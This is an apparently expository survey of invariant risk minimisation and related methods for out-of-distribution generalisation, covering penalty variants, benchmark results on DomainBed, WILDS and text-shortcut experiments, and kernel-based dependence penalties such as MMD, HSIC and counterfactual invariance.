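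The two unwanted solutions exist only when the digit is wrong less than about 14.6% of the time. In the original Colored MNIST it is wrong 25% of the time, which explains why IRMv1 worked there. The harm is also limited in this example, because all three trained predictors follow the digit's sign and have the same accuracy. When Kamath and colleagues trained networks on images with these frequencies, IRMv1 did about as badly as ERM at test time, not worse. The predicted gap became clearer when the network processed the digit and the colour separately.

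#### Comparing environments directly

Huh and Baidya (2022), in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found*, trace the problem to the form of the penalty. For squared error and a model output o, IRMv1 requires the average of oY to equal the average of o² in each environment. Both averages can change with the environment, so the penalty doesn't require any quantity to be equal across environments. Huh and Baidya instead require the average of oY to be the same in all environments. In the two-bit example this average is a(0.9 − c) + b(c − 0.1), which is the same for two different values of c only if a = b. The constraint therefore removes colour, and minimising the loss then gives the weight 0.8. The constraint is linear in the outputs, so it has no misleading extra solutions.

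Huh and Baidya prove that, for linear models, the method removes all spurious features if there are more environments than spurious dimensions, the same threshold as before. They also assume that the labels and the invariant features have the same distribution in every environment. This assumption excludes the three-variable example of Arjovsky and colleagues, in which the variance σ² changes between environments. In that example, only predictors uncorrelated with Y satisfy the constraint, and the best of them always predicts 0.

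Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, compare the losses themselves. Their method V-REx minimises

Σₑ Rₑ(f) + λ · Var(R₁, …, Rₙ),

where the second term is the variance of the losses across the n training environments. The reasoning is that the loss of a fixed model is linear in the distribution of the data. A model that goes by colour alone makes 10% errors where 10% of the colours are wrong and 20% where 20% are, and along the same line it will make 90% errors where 90% are. If the losses are equal, the line is flat, and the model's loss stays the same however far the shift continues in that direction. A second version extrapolates explicitly. With two environments it may, for instance, minimise twice the larger loss minus the smaller one. Both versions can increase the loss in the easier environment, and Krueger and colleagues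 argue that this is sometimes necessary.

V-REx solves the two-bit example, because the digit alone with weight 0.8 has the lowest loss among predictors with equal losses. It fails when one environment is noisier than another. In the three-variable example, the causal predictor has losses of 10 and 20, and V-REx penalises this difference heavily, whereas predicting Y from its effect X₂ gives a loss of exactly 1 in both environments. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish noise from a poor fit and that IRM is better in such cases. They prove that equal losses can be enough to identify causes, but the three-variable example shows that this result requires some restriction on the noise. Xie, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Variance Penalization*, considered the theory behind V-REx incomplete and proposed a slightly different variance penalty, with a rule for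 choosing its weight.

#### Invariance as a game

*Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2020) avoids the linear approximation. Each environment has its own classifier on top of φ, and the model's prediction is the average of these classifiers. Training adjusts each classifier in turn to reduce the loss of the average in that classifier's environment. It reaches a *Nash equilibrium* when changing any one classifier alone would not reduce the loss in its environment.

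At such an equilibrium, the average is an invariant predictor. Suppose some other classifier w′ had a lower loss than the average in environment e. With n environments, the classifier for e could change to n·w′ minus the sum of the others, which would make the average equal to w′ and reduce the loss in e. This contradicts the equilibrium. The argument works for any class of classifiers closed under addition and scaling, so it also applies to many non-linear classifiers. The converse also holds, so the equilibria correspond exactly to the invariant predictors.

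Finding an equilibrium is harder. Ahuja and colleagues know of no procedure guaranteed to reach one in games of this type, and in their experiments training oscillated. On a coloured version of Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, the model alternated between about 88% training accuracy, when it used colour, and 75%, when it mostly did not. One of their variants keeps the whole input as φ. For a fully flexible classifier, no exact equilibrium then exists on such data because the best use of colour differs between the environments, which may be why training oscillates. Ahuja and colleagues stop training in the low-accuracy phase, below a threshold chosen by inspecting the accuracy curve. This rule works only if the invariant model fits the training data worse than the model that isn't invariant.

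### Problems with exact invariance

IRM can fail even when its exact problem is solved. One reason is that there may be several invariant predictors. Kamath and colleagues construct two features, each equal to −1, 0 or 1, such that the average label is 0.3 times either feature in every environment. No invariant predictor can use both. Using the first feature gives a loss of 0.47 in every environment, while using the second gives a loss between 0.455 and 0.5, depending on how often that feature is 0. If the second feature is rarely 0 in the training environments, IRM will choose it, although its loss can be as high as 0.5 in other environments.

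Invariance across the training environments may also fail to extend to new ones. Kamath and colleagues consider environments whose data distribution depends on an underlying parameter. They show that if the distribution varies continuously with the parameter, even infinitely many training environments from one part of the parameter's range may not be enough to ensure invariance over the rest. If it varies analytically, meaning that its behaviour on any small interval determines its behaviour everywhere, almost any two environments are enough for exact IRM, at least when there are finitely many possible inputs and labels.

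Finite samples cause a more practical problem. In a random sample, no correlation is exactly equal across environments, so there may be no useful predictor that satisfies the condition exactly. Kamath and colleagues took three environments on which IRM works and changed each frequency by at most half a percentage point, as sampling might. With an infinite λ, the only remaining solution was to always predict 0. λ therefore has to be large, but not too large for the amount of data, and Kamath and colleagues know of no principled way to choose it.

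### When ERM does as well

Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, ask how much data each method needs. Under *covariate shift*, the distribution of inputs changes between environments but the average label for a given input does not. ERM and IRM then converge to the same predictor. Suppose that there are H candidate models and the loss is at most L. To come within ν of the lowest loss with probability 1 − δ, ERM needs about

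(8L²/ν²) · log(2H/δ)

examples. For large H, the bound for IRM is the same with 4H in place of 2H. With a million candidates and δ = 0.05, that is 4% more data.

IRM and ERM differ when spurious features are effects of the label or share a hidden cause with it. ERM then remains biased however much data it has. For linear models, IRM needs a number of examples proportional to 1/ε² to get within √ε of the right weights. Ahuja and colleagues extend this result to polynomial models, but the number of environments must then grow like dᵖ for d inputs and degree p, which is on the order of 400 for 20 inputs and degree 2. In their tests with a hidden common cause, ERM had an error of 70% and IRM had an error of 45%, which is not far from guessing.

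The equality under covariate shift assumes that every environment covers the whole range of inputs. Without that, the two methods can be equally bad. In *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021) study labels that depend only on the invariant features, as when an annotator labels a clear photograph by the animal and ignores the background. They call such features *fully informative*. Suppose a feature x₁ = ±1 always equals the label and a spurious feature x₂ = ±1 usually does. Any linear classifier that gives x₁ a larger weight than x₂ makes no errors. It therefore has the lowest possible error rate in every environment and satisfies IRM's condition, even with infinitely many environments. But a classifier with a weight of 1 on x₁ and 0.5 on x₂ will misclassify a test example whose label is +1 if x₂ equals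 −10.

In some of these cases, no algorithm can be sure of choosing the right boundary. This happens when there is a gap between the two classes in the training data, so that many boundaries fit perfectly, and new environments can contain invariant features that fall between those boundaries, in the gap or elsewhere. Ahuja and colleagues therefore assume that the invariant features stay within the range seen in training, but make no such assumption about the spurious ones.

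Their repair is an *information bottleneck*, which favours the representation that carries the least information among those that predict well. If x₂ agrees with the label 90% of the time, the pair of features has an entropy of 1.02 (in natural units) and x₁ alone has 0.69, so the bottleneck drops x₂. In practice they add the variance of the model's output to the IRMv1 objective:

Σₑ [ Rₑ(φ) + λ·(IRMv1 penalty) + γ·Var(φ) ].

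Variance is easier to compute than entropy and bounds it from above. The extra term also speeds up training. In the two-feature example, by the time training with this term has reduced the weight on the spurious feature to 0.1% of the weight on the other feature, the ratio under plain ERM is still at least 9%.

The bottleneck can't replace the invariance penalty. If the label is the exclusive-or of two bits plus noise, and a single spurious bit predicts it better in training, the spurious bit also has the lower entropy, so the bottleneck favours it too. Ahuja and colleagues prove that combining the bottleneck with the penalty works in linear settings of both kinds, but the combined objective is hard to tune. On a test problem with fully informative features and three environments, it had zero error, compared with 45% for IRM. With six environments, the combined objective had 43% error, while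 the bottleneck without the invariance penalty had 2%.

### Inferring the environments

All these methods require each example to be labelled with its environment. Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, infer the environments instead. They train a reference model, usually by ERM, then hold it fixed and divide the examples into two environments to maximise its IRMv1 penalty. They then train a new model on those environments with IRM or Group DRO.

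If the reference model uses only the spurious feature, the split that most violates invariance puts the examples where that feature agrees with the label in one environment and the rest in the other. In Colored MNIST, colour would then always match the label in one environment and never in the other. These environments differ much more than the original two, where colour matches the label 80% and 90% of the time, so inferred environments can work better than the given ones.

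The method depends on the reference model having learned the wrong feature. Creager and colleagues state that the ideal division requires knowing either the spurious feature or a model that extracts it. On Colored MNIST, ERM provides such a model because colour is the best predictor in the pooled data. In the two-bit example of Kamath and colleagues, the digit is the best predictor. With a reference model that used only the digit, the method would divide the data by whether the digit agrees with the label, and IRM would then discard the digit and keep the colour.

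No algorithm can avoid this without outside information. Suppose that shape and colour each agree with the label 80% of the time, independently of each other. Swapping their roles leaves the distribution of the pooled data unchanged, so the pooled data cannot be used to determine which feature will still predict the label in other environments. That information has to come from environment labels, knowledge of the task, or an assumption, such as that ERM learns the spurious feature first. Real environment labels can therefore be valuable. On the three-colour dataset of Guo and colleagues, at ρ = 0.8, test accuracy was 43% with inferred environments and 58% with the true ones.

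In *Quantifying Distributional Invariance in Causal Subgraph for IRM-Free Graph Generalization*, Qiu, Zou and colleagues (2025) propose another substitute for environment labels, for networks that classify graphs such as molecules. They assume that changes of environment mostly affect the non-causal parts of a graph, and from this and other assumptions they derive that the causal part is the one whose distribution shifts least. They estimate the shift from the size of the network's internal representation, which tends to shrink on unfamiliar inputs. This may suit molecules, whose properties often depend on a few recurring substructures. But choosing the part that shifts least would be unreliable as a general rule. In the three-variable example, the variance of the cause X₁ doubles between the two environments, while that of the effect X₂ slightly less than doubles, from 21 to 41.

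## How well has invariant risk minimisation worked in classification?

IRM has clearly outperformed ERM in tests where researchers made the strength of a shortcut differ between the training environments. When the environments are existing divisions of the data, such as hospitals or cameras, IRM has usually done no better than ERM and sometimes much worse. Researchers also chose the penalty weight λ differently across tests, and on some datasets that choice determines which method performs better.

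### Tuning without test data

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared ERM, IRM and seven other methods on DomainBed, their suite of seven image datasets (*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, 2020). The datasets include Colored MNIST, a set of wildlife photographs from different cameras, and a mix of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. They held out each environment in turn as the test set and trained on the rest. For every method and test environment, they tried 20 random settings of the *hyperparameters*, which are choices such as λ and the learning rate that training does not adjust. They trained 45,900 networks in all.

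Someone then has to pick one of the 20 settings. In ordinary machine learning, people usually do this by measuring accuracy on held-out data that resemble the test data, but here no such data exist. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried three selection rules, and the table gives the resulting OOD accuracy in per cent.

| Data used to choose the hyperparameters | ERM, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST | ERM, all seven datasets | IRM, all seven datasets |
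|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out examples from the training environments | 52.0 | 51.8 | 67.0 | 66.0 |
| Each training environment, left out in turn | 34.2 | 36.3 | 63.8 | 62.9 |
| Examples from the test environment | 58.5 | 70.2 | 68.9 | 69.2 |

The Colored MNIST figures are averages over three test environments. Only one of these is paired with two training environments in which colour is a reliable guide to the label, so a network that scored 10% on that one and 73% on the other two would average 52%.

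With the first rule, IRM's advantage on Colored MNIST disappears. In the original set-up, colour predicts the label correctly about 85% of the time in training, and shape 75% of the time. Networks that rely on colour therefore score best on held-out training data, so the rule selects the setting where the penalty had the least effect. The second rule doesn't help, because it holds out one of the two training environments and IRM needs at least two to compare. The third rule recovers the advantage, but it uses labelled data from the test environment. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't consider it a valid way to compare methods, and they allowed only one evaluation on the test data per setting.

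Tuning does not explain IRM's results on the other six datasets. Without Colored MNIST, IRM's average is 1.1 points below ERM's under the first rule and 1.8 points below under the third. In these six datasets, a new environment changes how the images look but probably not which label belongs to an image. This is close to covariate shift, under which ERM and IRM converge to the same predictor given enough data. Most of DomainBed was therefore unlikely to show a benefit from IRM.

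ERM also performed better than in earlier work. With a larger network, more varied image distortions during training and careful tuning, it beat the best published results on four standard datasets by 0.8 to 2.0 points. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that other methods might improve with the same changes, but in their comparison none beat ERM's average by more than one point under any model-selection rule. *ERM++* (2023) tuned ERM further and outperformed recent methods on DomainBed.

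### Hospitals, cameras and reviewers

*WILDS* (2020) collects ten datasets with shifts that occur in practice, such as training and test data from different hospitals, wildlife cameras or product reviewers. Its tuning rule is fairer to IRM than DomainBed's first rule because the WILDS team chose λ on a third set of environments, separate from the training and test environments. The validation data therefore contained a shift similar in kind to the test shift.

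IRM still scored below ERM on eight of the nine datasets it was tested on. On photographs from new cameras, a score that counts rare species as much as common ones fell from 31.0 with ERM to 15.1 with IRM. On microscope images of cells from new laboratory batches, accuracy fell from 29.9% to 8.2%. On a task of predicting the properties of molecules with unfamiliar structures, average precision fell from 27.2% to 15.6%. The other differences were smaller. For tumour detection in a new hospital, ERM scored 70.3% and IRM 64.2%, but results varied by six to eight points between runs of the same method.

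The exception was a dataset of online comments, where the task is to recognise toxic comments regardless of which demographic group they mention. IRM raised accuracy on the worst subpopulation from 56.0% to 66.3%. But the WILDS implementation of IRM also showed the model more examples from the minority subpopulation, and the team attributes the gain to those extra examples.

A shortage of environments can't fully explain these results, because the training data include more than 200 cameras and more than 5,000 reviewers. But many of the environments are small. Each batch in the cell dataset contains one sample for each of 1,139 treatments, which may be too few to estimate the penalty well. No one designed these environments to differ in the strength of a particular shortcut, either.

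### Language inference

Dranker, He and Belinkov (2021), in *IRM—when it works and when it doesn't*, moved from artificial to natural data in three steps. Their task was natural language inference, which is deciding whether one sentence, the premise, implies another, the hypothesis. Models often learn shortcuts for this task, such as treating a negation in the hypothesis as a sign of contradiction, or many shared words as a sign that the premise implies the hypothesis.

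The first experiment used a toy version in which the sentences were strings of letters and an added letter indicated the correct answer 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. With the added letter reversed at test time, ERM's accuracy was 0% and IRM's was 100%.

In the second step they used real sentence pairs and fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model. They put a marker in front of each hypothesis that matched the label for 70% of examples in one environment and 90% in the other. On test pairs where the marker was always wrong, ERM scored 79.2% and IRM 83.5%, while a model trained without markers scored 88.9%, so IRM had evidently not removed the shortcut. IRM gained little over ERM because ERM had not relied much on the marker, which is right only 80% of the time, while the sentences themselves allow about 90% accuracy.

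The third step used shortcuts already present in the data. To measure the negation shortcut and others like it, Dranker and colleagues trained a separate model on the hypothesis alone. They then sampled two environments in which this model's confident predictions were right 70% and 90% of the time. IRM raised accuracy from 62.6% to 65.1% on test pairs where these predictions were wrong, but lowered it from 97.4% to 91.4% on pairs where they were right. For the shared-words shortcut, IRM raised the F1 score, a measure of accuracy that balances the classes, from 62.7 to 64.1, with a standard deviation of 3.9 between runs. Some later runs of IRM produced nearly the same output for every input.

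IRM did best when the shortcut was strong, most examples contained it, and there was plenty of data. With less data, ERM usually did better on the natural shortcuts. Grunenwald and colleagues cite this study for a test that used natural genres of text as environments, but all of the study's environments were constructed.

### Three ways for a shortcut to arise

Grunenwald and colleagues report much larger gains. They wanted to know whether IRM's success depends on the process that links a shortcut to the label, and they built two training environments and a test set for each of three processes:

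- *Label-generated features.* The label itself produces the shortcut. They inserted a word throughout each text, such as "moon" for one class of book review and "sun" for the other. The word matched the label 70% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and never in the test set.
- *Confounding.* A hidden variable influences both the label and the shortcut. They changed some of the training labels to match such a variable and inserted a word that indicated its value. The word was wrong 1% of the time in one environment, 10% in the other and always in the test set.
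- *Selection bias.* The link comes from how people collect the data. Here they left the texts alone and chose which ones to include. For example, 70% of the film descriptions in one environment and 90% in the other were long romances or short thrillers, and the test set had only short romances and long thrillers.

They applied each process to three tasks: predicting whether readers found an Amazon book review helpful, which of four topics a news article is about, and whether a film is a thriller or a romance. A pretrained language model, DistilBERT, turned each text into 768 numbers. They froze this encoder and trained only a linear layer on top of it. Both methods therefore adjusted the same weights on the same features, so any difference between them came from the training objective. The experiment is also close to the linear models for which IRM has guarantees. Rosenfeld and colleagues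 constructed a non-linear predictor that switches abruptly to a different rule away from the training data, which a linear layer on fixed features can't do.

| Origin of the shortcut | Task | In-distribution accuracy (%), ERM / IRM | OOD accuracy (%), ERM / IRM | OOD gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-generated | Book reviews | 81.4 / 75.8 | 11.7 / 67.2 | 55.5 |
| Label-generated | News | 81.0 / 76.9 | 41.7 / 79.8 | 38.1 |
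| Label-generated | Films | 81.2 / 79.0 | 14.7 / 72.8 | 58.1 |
| Confounding | Book reviews | 86.9 / 83.3 | 50.1 / 63.8 | 13.7 |
| Confounding | News | 86.2 / 74.5 | 24.4 / 69.9 | 45.5 |
| Confounding | Films | 74.0 / 71.8 | 62.2 / 69.1 | 6.9 |
| Selection bias | Book reviews | 84.3 / 78.8 | 54.4 / 72.1 | 17.7 |
| Selection bias | News | 92.6 / 88.1 | 75.6 / 83.6 | 8.0 |
| Selection bias | Films | 79.4 / 71.6 | 20.9 / 70.1 | 49.2 |

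IRM beat ERM on the out-of-distribution (OOD) test set in all nine settings, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points, but was 2.2 to 11.7 points less accurate on data like the training data. Its OOD accuracy stayed between 64% and 84%, while ERM's ranged from 12% to 76%, so the size of the gain depended mainly on how badly ERM did. IRM didn't clearly fail on any of the three processes.

These results call for some caution because Grunenwald and colleagues tuned IRM with data from the shifted distribution. According to the appendix, they set λ to 100 because it gave good OOD accuracy. ERM was more accurate in-distribution in every setting, so ordinary validation would have favoured it over IRM, as it did on Colored MNIST. The exact value of λ mattered less, because for label-generated features and selection bias, IRM beat ERM in most conditions at every λ they tried between 50 and 125, often by a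 wide margin.

The confounding results are less secure. ERM has higher OOD accuracy than IRM in all 12 confounding conditions in the appendix's comparison of λ values, although the accompanying text states that IRM always does better. For example, on news articles with 20% label noise, the appendix lists 81.4% for ERM and 78.3% for the best version of IRM. The paper doesn't reconcile these figures with the main results.

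Label noise also strongly affects how IRM compares with ERM. In the label-generated settings, Grunenwald and colleagues replaced 20% of the training labels at random, so that the text would predict the label no better than the inserted word did. For news articles with clean labels, ERM's OOD accuracy was 80.7% and IRM's was 73.3% with λ at 100. With 25% noise, ERM's accuracy fell to 30.9% and IRM's was 80.5%.

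This probably helps explain why Dranker and colleagues found a gain of only 4.3 points with a very similar inserted marker. Their labels were clean, so the sentences predicted the label better than the marker did. They also fine-tuned all of BERT instead of a single layer. Because the two studies differ in both respects, comparing them doesn't show how much of the difference in gains is due to the frozen encoder.

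### Gender and actors' names

Two further experiments by Grunenwald and colleagues use less artificial shortcuts. The first draws on Bias in Bios, a collection of 397,000 short biographies labelled with profession and gender. Each task was to tell apart two professions, one mostly male and one mostly female in the collection, such as physician and nurse. The researchers resampled the biographies so that gender matched the profession's majority in 99% of one training environment and 80% of the other. In the test set, every physician was a woman and every nurse was a man. The model didn't receive gender as an input, but names and pronouns in the biographies reveal it.

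Across ten pairs of professions, IRM raised average out-of-distribution accuracy from 43.35% to 78.78%, with gains on every pair. The gain was larger for professions with similar biographies (28.3% to 72.3%) than for those with dissimilar ones (58.4% to 85.3%), where the text contains more clues besides gender. The hardest pair was attorney and paralegal, where IRM raised accuracy from 8.4% to only 47.1%.

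The link between gender and profession occurs naturally in this data, but the environments are artificial. Grunenwald and colleagues also flipped 25% of the training labels, because each profession's vocabulary otherwise predicted the label much better than gender did. In a separate six-way task, ERM alone reached 70.6% with the gender link reversed. The problem IRM solved may therefore be milder in ordinary data.

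The second experiment, ActorCorr, uses film reviews. In 5% of the training reviews, an actor's name was replaced, usually with Morgan Freeman's if the review was positive and Adam Sandler's if it was negative. The names matched the sentiment 100% of the time in one environment and 85% in the other. The model was tested on each review in its original form, with the matching name, and with the misleading name. The table shows accuracy over all three versions, and how many points lower accuracy was with the misleading name than with the original review.

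| Model | Accuracy (%) | Cost in negative reviews | Cost in positive reviews | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 73.9 | 22.1 | 15.1 | 18.6 |
| IRM, λ = 10 | 74.5 | 17.9 | 11.4 | 14.6 |
| IRM, λ = 50 | 73.2 | 13.4 | 3.1 | 8.2 |
| IRM, λ = 75 | 72.6 | 12.4 | −0.1 | 6.1 |
| IRM, λ = 100 | 70.4 | 14.8 | −5.1 | 4.9 |

A stronger penalty reduced the average effect of the names but eventually reduced accuracy too. Part of the apparent improvement at λ = 100 comes from averaging opposite effects. The name that was expected to mislead the model lowered its accuracy by 14.8 points in negative reviews but raised it by 5.1 points in positive ones. The model was therefore still using the names, and no λ removed both effects. Grunenwald and colleagues suggest that DistilBERT had learned different associations for the two actors in pretraining, so a single penalty weight suppressed them at different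 rates.

They name the frozen encoder as a main limitation, since people usually fine-tune language models, and a larger trainable model might satisfy the penalty without generalising better. Another is that inserted words are much easier to isolate than the differences in style and vocabulary between real sources. They also did not compare IRM with alternatives such as Group DRO or reweighting.

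### Which environments work?

For IRM to work, the shortcut's link to the label must differ between environments. Grunenwald and colleagues tested this by varying the difference between two environments while keeping the shortcut's average strength fixed. With no difference, IRM gave the same result as ERM. A small difference was often enough for IRM to start discarding the shortcut, and its OOD accuracy tended to rise as the difference grew.

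Environments that reveal one shortcut may not help with another. Dranker and colleagues also tested their models on two existing sets of difficult language-inference examples that did not come from their own environments. IRM did about as well as ERM on one and worse on the other.

Peyrard, Ghotra and colleagues (2021), in *Invariant Language Modeling*, found a similar contrast when they continued the pretraining of two small language models. They used the game version of IRM, in which each environment has its own classifier. In one test, both environments held the same kind of text, but the second had its gendered words swapped. Even when the second was a tenth the size of the first, their method reduced gender bias as much as ordinary training did with equal amounts of both. When the environments were 11 existing types of text, such as film subtitles and news, the model predicted unfamiliar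 types of text somewhat better. But DistilBERT's average score on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, rose only from 72.1 to 72.5.

IRM can help little when the environments differ in their share of positive examples. Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, trained text classifiers on data from two sources, for tasks such as finding mentions of drug abuse in clinical notes. About 20% of the training texts from one source and about 80% from the other were positive, and the test set reversed these shares. Averaged over three datasets, accuracy on the worst subpopulation was 57% for ERM and 59% for IRM. Discarding training examples until both sources had the same share of positives gave 65%.

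A likely reason for IRM's poor result is that the shortcut here is the source, which is also the environment. A feature that reveals only the environment satisfies IRM's condition trivially, as in the three-colour version of Colored MNIST.

IRM also needs the relation it is supposed to keep to stay the same, and a change in class proportions can alter that relation. Suppose a word appears in 60% of descriptions of romances and 20% of descriptions of thrillers. If half of the films are romances, a description with that word has a 75% chance of being a romance. If only a tenth are, the chance is 25%, although writers use the word as before. IRM would treat the word as unstable. Grunenwald and colleagues avoided this by keeping the classes balanced, and they don't claim IRM would work on such tasks without that balance.

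In most of the successful tests, the researchers knew the shortcut and used that knowledge to build the environments. Someone who can do this can often rebalance the data instead, which worked better than IRM for Tan and colleagues. IRM would be most useful against a shortcut that nobody has identified, but then the shortcut's strength has to vary between the available environments.

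## How can kernels penalise dependence on a spurious attribute?

If each training example is labelled with the shortcut, such as the background of a photograph or the length of an answer, a trainer can directly penalise the model for outputs that depend on that shortcut. Unlike IRM, this approach needs only one environment. The penalty must be zero when there is no dependence, and gradient descent must be able to reduce it. Kernels provide measures of dependence that meet both requirements.

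### Turning a distribution into a vector

Averaging a kernel's features φ(x) over a distribution P gives a single vector, μ_P = E[φ(x)]. The *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) is the distance between the mean vectors of two distributions:

MMD²(P, Q) = ‖μ_P − μ_Q‖² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)],

where x and x′ are independent draws from P, and y and y′ are independent draws from Q. The last expression uses only the kernel, so it works even when φ is infinitely long. To estimate it from samples, one replaces each expectation with an average over pairs of examples. If these averages include the pairing of each example with itself, the estimate is too high on average, especially in small samples.

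Suppose a reward model gives short answers an average reward of 0.2 and long answers an average reward of 0.8. With the linear kernel k(x, x′) = xx′, each group's mean vector is its average reward, so the squared MMD between the groups is (0.8 − 0.2)² = 0.36.

Now suppose every short answer gets 0.5, while half of the long answers get 0.2 and half get 0.8. Both averages are 0.5, so the linear kernel gives an MMD of 0. A Gaussian kernel with width 0.6 still detects the difference. Two short answers always have a similarity of 1. Two long answers have a similarity of 1 half the time and e⁻¹ ≈ 0.368 otherwise, which averages 0.684. A short and a long answer have a similarity of e^(−0.25) ≈ 0.779. The squared MMD is therefore

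1 + 0.684 − 2 × 0.779 ≈ 0.126.

The Gaussian kernel is *characteristic*, meaning that different distributions always have different mean vectors, so its MMD is zero only if the two distributions are the same. But the width matters in practice, because with a width of 10 the squared MMD in this example is about 0.000002, and a penalty that small would hardly affect training.

### Attributes with many values

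MMD compares two distributions, which suits an attribute with two values. For an attribute with more, Makar, Packer and colleagues (2021), in *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, suggest either adding up the MMDs of all pairs of values or using the *Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion* (HSIC). HSIC is the squared size of the covariance between the kernel features of one variable and those of another. Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, give the usual estimate from n examples:

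HSIC ≈ (1/n²) · tr(K H L H).

Here K holds the kernel values between all pairs of outputs, L holds those between all pairs of attribute values, and tr sums the diagonal entries of the product. The matrix H has 1 − 1/n on the diagonal and −1/n elsewhere, so multiplying by it subtracts the averages. HSIC is large when examples with similar attributes also tend to have similar outputs.

With linear kernels, HSIC is the squared covariance. If half of the answers are long (coded 1) with an average reward of 0.8, and half are short (coded 0) with an average reward of 0.2, the covariance is 0.15 and HSIC is 0.0225. This is the squared MMD divided by 16. Linear HSIC can miss a preference for medium-length answers, because the covariance between length and reward may be zero. With Gaussian kernels on both variables, HSIC is zero only if the variables are independent.

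Greenfeld and Shalit (2019), in *Robust Learning with the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion*, use HSIC as the training loss itself. They train a model so that its errors are independent of its inputs, to make the model more robust to covariate shift.

### From invariant features to a training penalty

An early method of this family looked for features with the same distribution in every environment. Muandet, Balduzzi and Schölkopf (2013), in *Domain Generalization via Invariant Feature Representation*, compute a mean vector for each environment and define the *distributional variance* as the average squared distance of these vectors from their centre. For two environments, this is a quarter of the squared MMD. Their algorithm, DICA, chooses a few combinations of kernel features that preserve the relation between input and label while keeping the distributional variance and the complexity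 of the transformation low. This is an eigenvalue problem, so it doesn't need gradient descent. They also prove a bound on the gap between training error and error in new environments, and the bound grows with the distributional variance.

The measured gains were small. In identifying a type of blood cell in a patient absent from training, DICA raised average accuracy from 92.0% to 92.7% with a standard classifier, and from 93.2% to 94.8% with one that also used the similarity between patients. Accuracy varied by several points between patients. In predicting the severity of Parkinson's disease from voice recordings, DICA lowered the error from 9.58 to 8.40 points on a clinical scale, but ordinary kernel principal component analysis, which does not use patient identity, lowered it almost as much, to 8.54.

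Muandet and colleagues suggest using the distributional variance as a penalty during training, so that the features and the classifier are learned together. For a recorded attribute Z with values 0 and 1, a penalised objective of this kind is

average loss + λ · MMD²(outputs where Z = 0, outputs where Z = 1).

Makar and colleagues show how such a penalty affects a linear model with weights w. Let Δ be the difference between the average input at Z = 0 and at Z = 1. If the MMD is at most τ, the component of w along Δ has length at most τ/‖Δ‖. The penalty therefore shrinks the weights that separate, say, land backgrounds from water backgrounds, without constraining w in other directions.

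DICA assumes that the relation between input and label is stable or changes smoothly. If environments differ in their share of positive labels, any feature that predicts the label well will have a different distribution in each, and matching the distributions would remove that feature. *Domain Generalization via Conditional Invariant Representation* (2018) therefore matches the distributions within each class, as Guo and colleagues later did to stop IRM's features from encoding the environment. Trainers who penalise dependence on a recorded attribute can likewise compare all the outputs at once or compare them separately for each label.

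### Counterfactual invariance

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, show that the right choice depends on how the data arose. They start from stress tests, in which someone changes a part of the input that should not matter and checks whether the output changes. Let X(z) be the input that would have occurred if the attribute Z had been z and everything else had been the same. A model f is *counterfactually invariant* to Z if

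f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′,

except on a set of examples with probability zero.

Counterfactual invariance resembles invariance under transformations, but it doesn't require specifying the transformation. That would be hard for an attribute such as sentiment, because a less satisfied customer would have written a different review. If the changes form a transformation group, averaging a kernel over the group can build in the invariance. However, each review exists in only one version, so ordinary data can't show whether a model is counterfactually invariant. Veitch and colleagues therefore derive conditions that every counterfactually invariant model satisfies and that can be checked in ordinary data.

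Such a model can use only the part of the input that Z does not affect. Whether this part is statistically independent of Z depends on the causal structure:

| How the data arise | Example | What a counterfactually invariant model satisfies |
|---|---|---|
| The label affects the input | Predicting a film's rating from a review, with genre as the attribute | f(X) is independent of Z given Y |
| The input affects the label, and a hidden common cause links Z and Y | Predicting from its text whether readers find a review helpful, with sentiment as the attribute | f(X) is independent of Z |
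| The input affects the label, and Z and Y both influence which examples people collect | The same task, on a site that drops most reviews that are both negative and unhelpful | f(X) is independent of Z given Y |

The last row also requires that Z and Y have no hidden common cause, and that Z and the part of the input that Z does not affect together contain all the information the input carries about Y.

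In the film example, suppose there are equally many comedies and horror films, and 70% of the comedies but only 30% of the horror films have good ratings. A model that predicts every rating correctly from words such as "excellent" ignores genre, but its output is still positive for 70% of the comedies and 30% of the horror films. With a linear kernel and outputs of 0 and 1, the marginal penalty, which compares all the comedies with all the horror films, is (0.7 − 0.3)² = 0.16. The conditional penalty is 0 because it only compares comedies and horror films with the same rating, and the model gives those the same output.

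A strong marginal penalty can even encourage such a model to use genre. Without using genre, the model can give positive outputs equally often for both genres only if it treats good and bad reviews alike, which makes its accuracy 50%. If it uses genre, it can label two in seven good reviews of comedies as negative and two in seven bad reviews of horror films as positive. Its outputs are then positive for half of each genre, and its accuracy is 80%.

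The conditional penalty is the wrong one for helpfulness. Suppose people who buy books write more positive reviews and vote "helpful" more readily. Across all reviews, how informative a review is may be unrelated to its sentiment, but among those voted helpful, an uninformative review is more likely to be about a book and therefore positive. The conditional penalty would then penalise even a model that judges only how informative the text is.

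Veitch and colleagues point out that these conditions are also competing definitions of fairness when Z is an attribute such as sex or race. Marginal independence is demographic parity, and conditional independence is equalised odds. Which one follows from counterfactual fairness depends on the causal structure.

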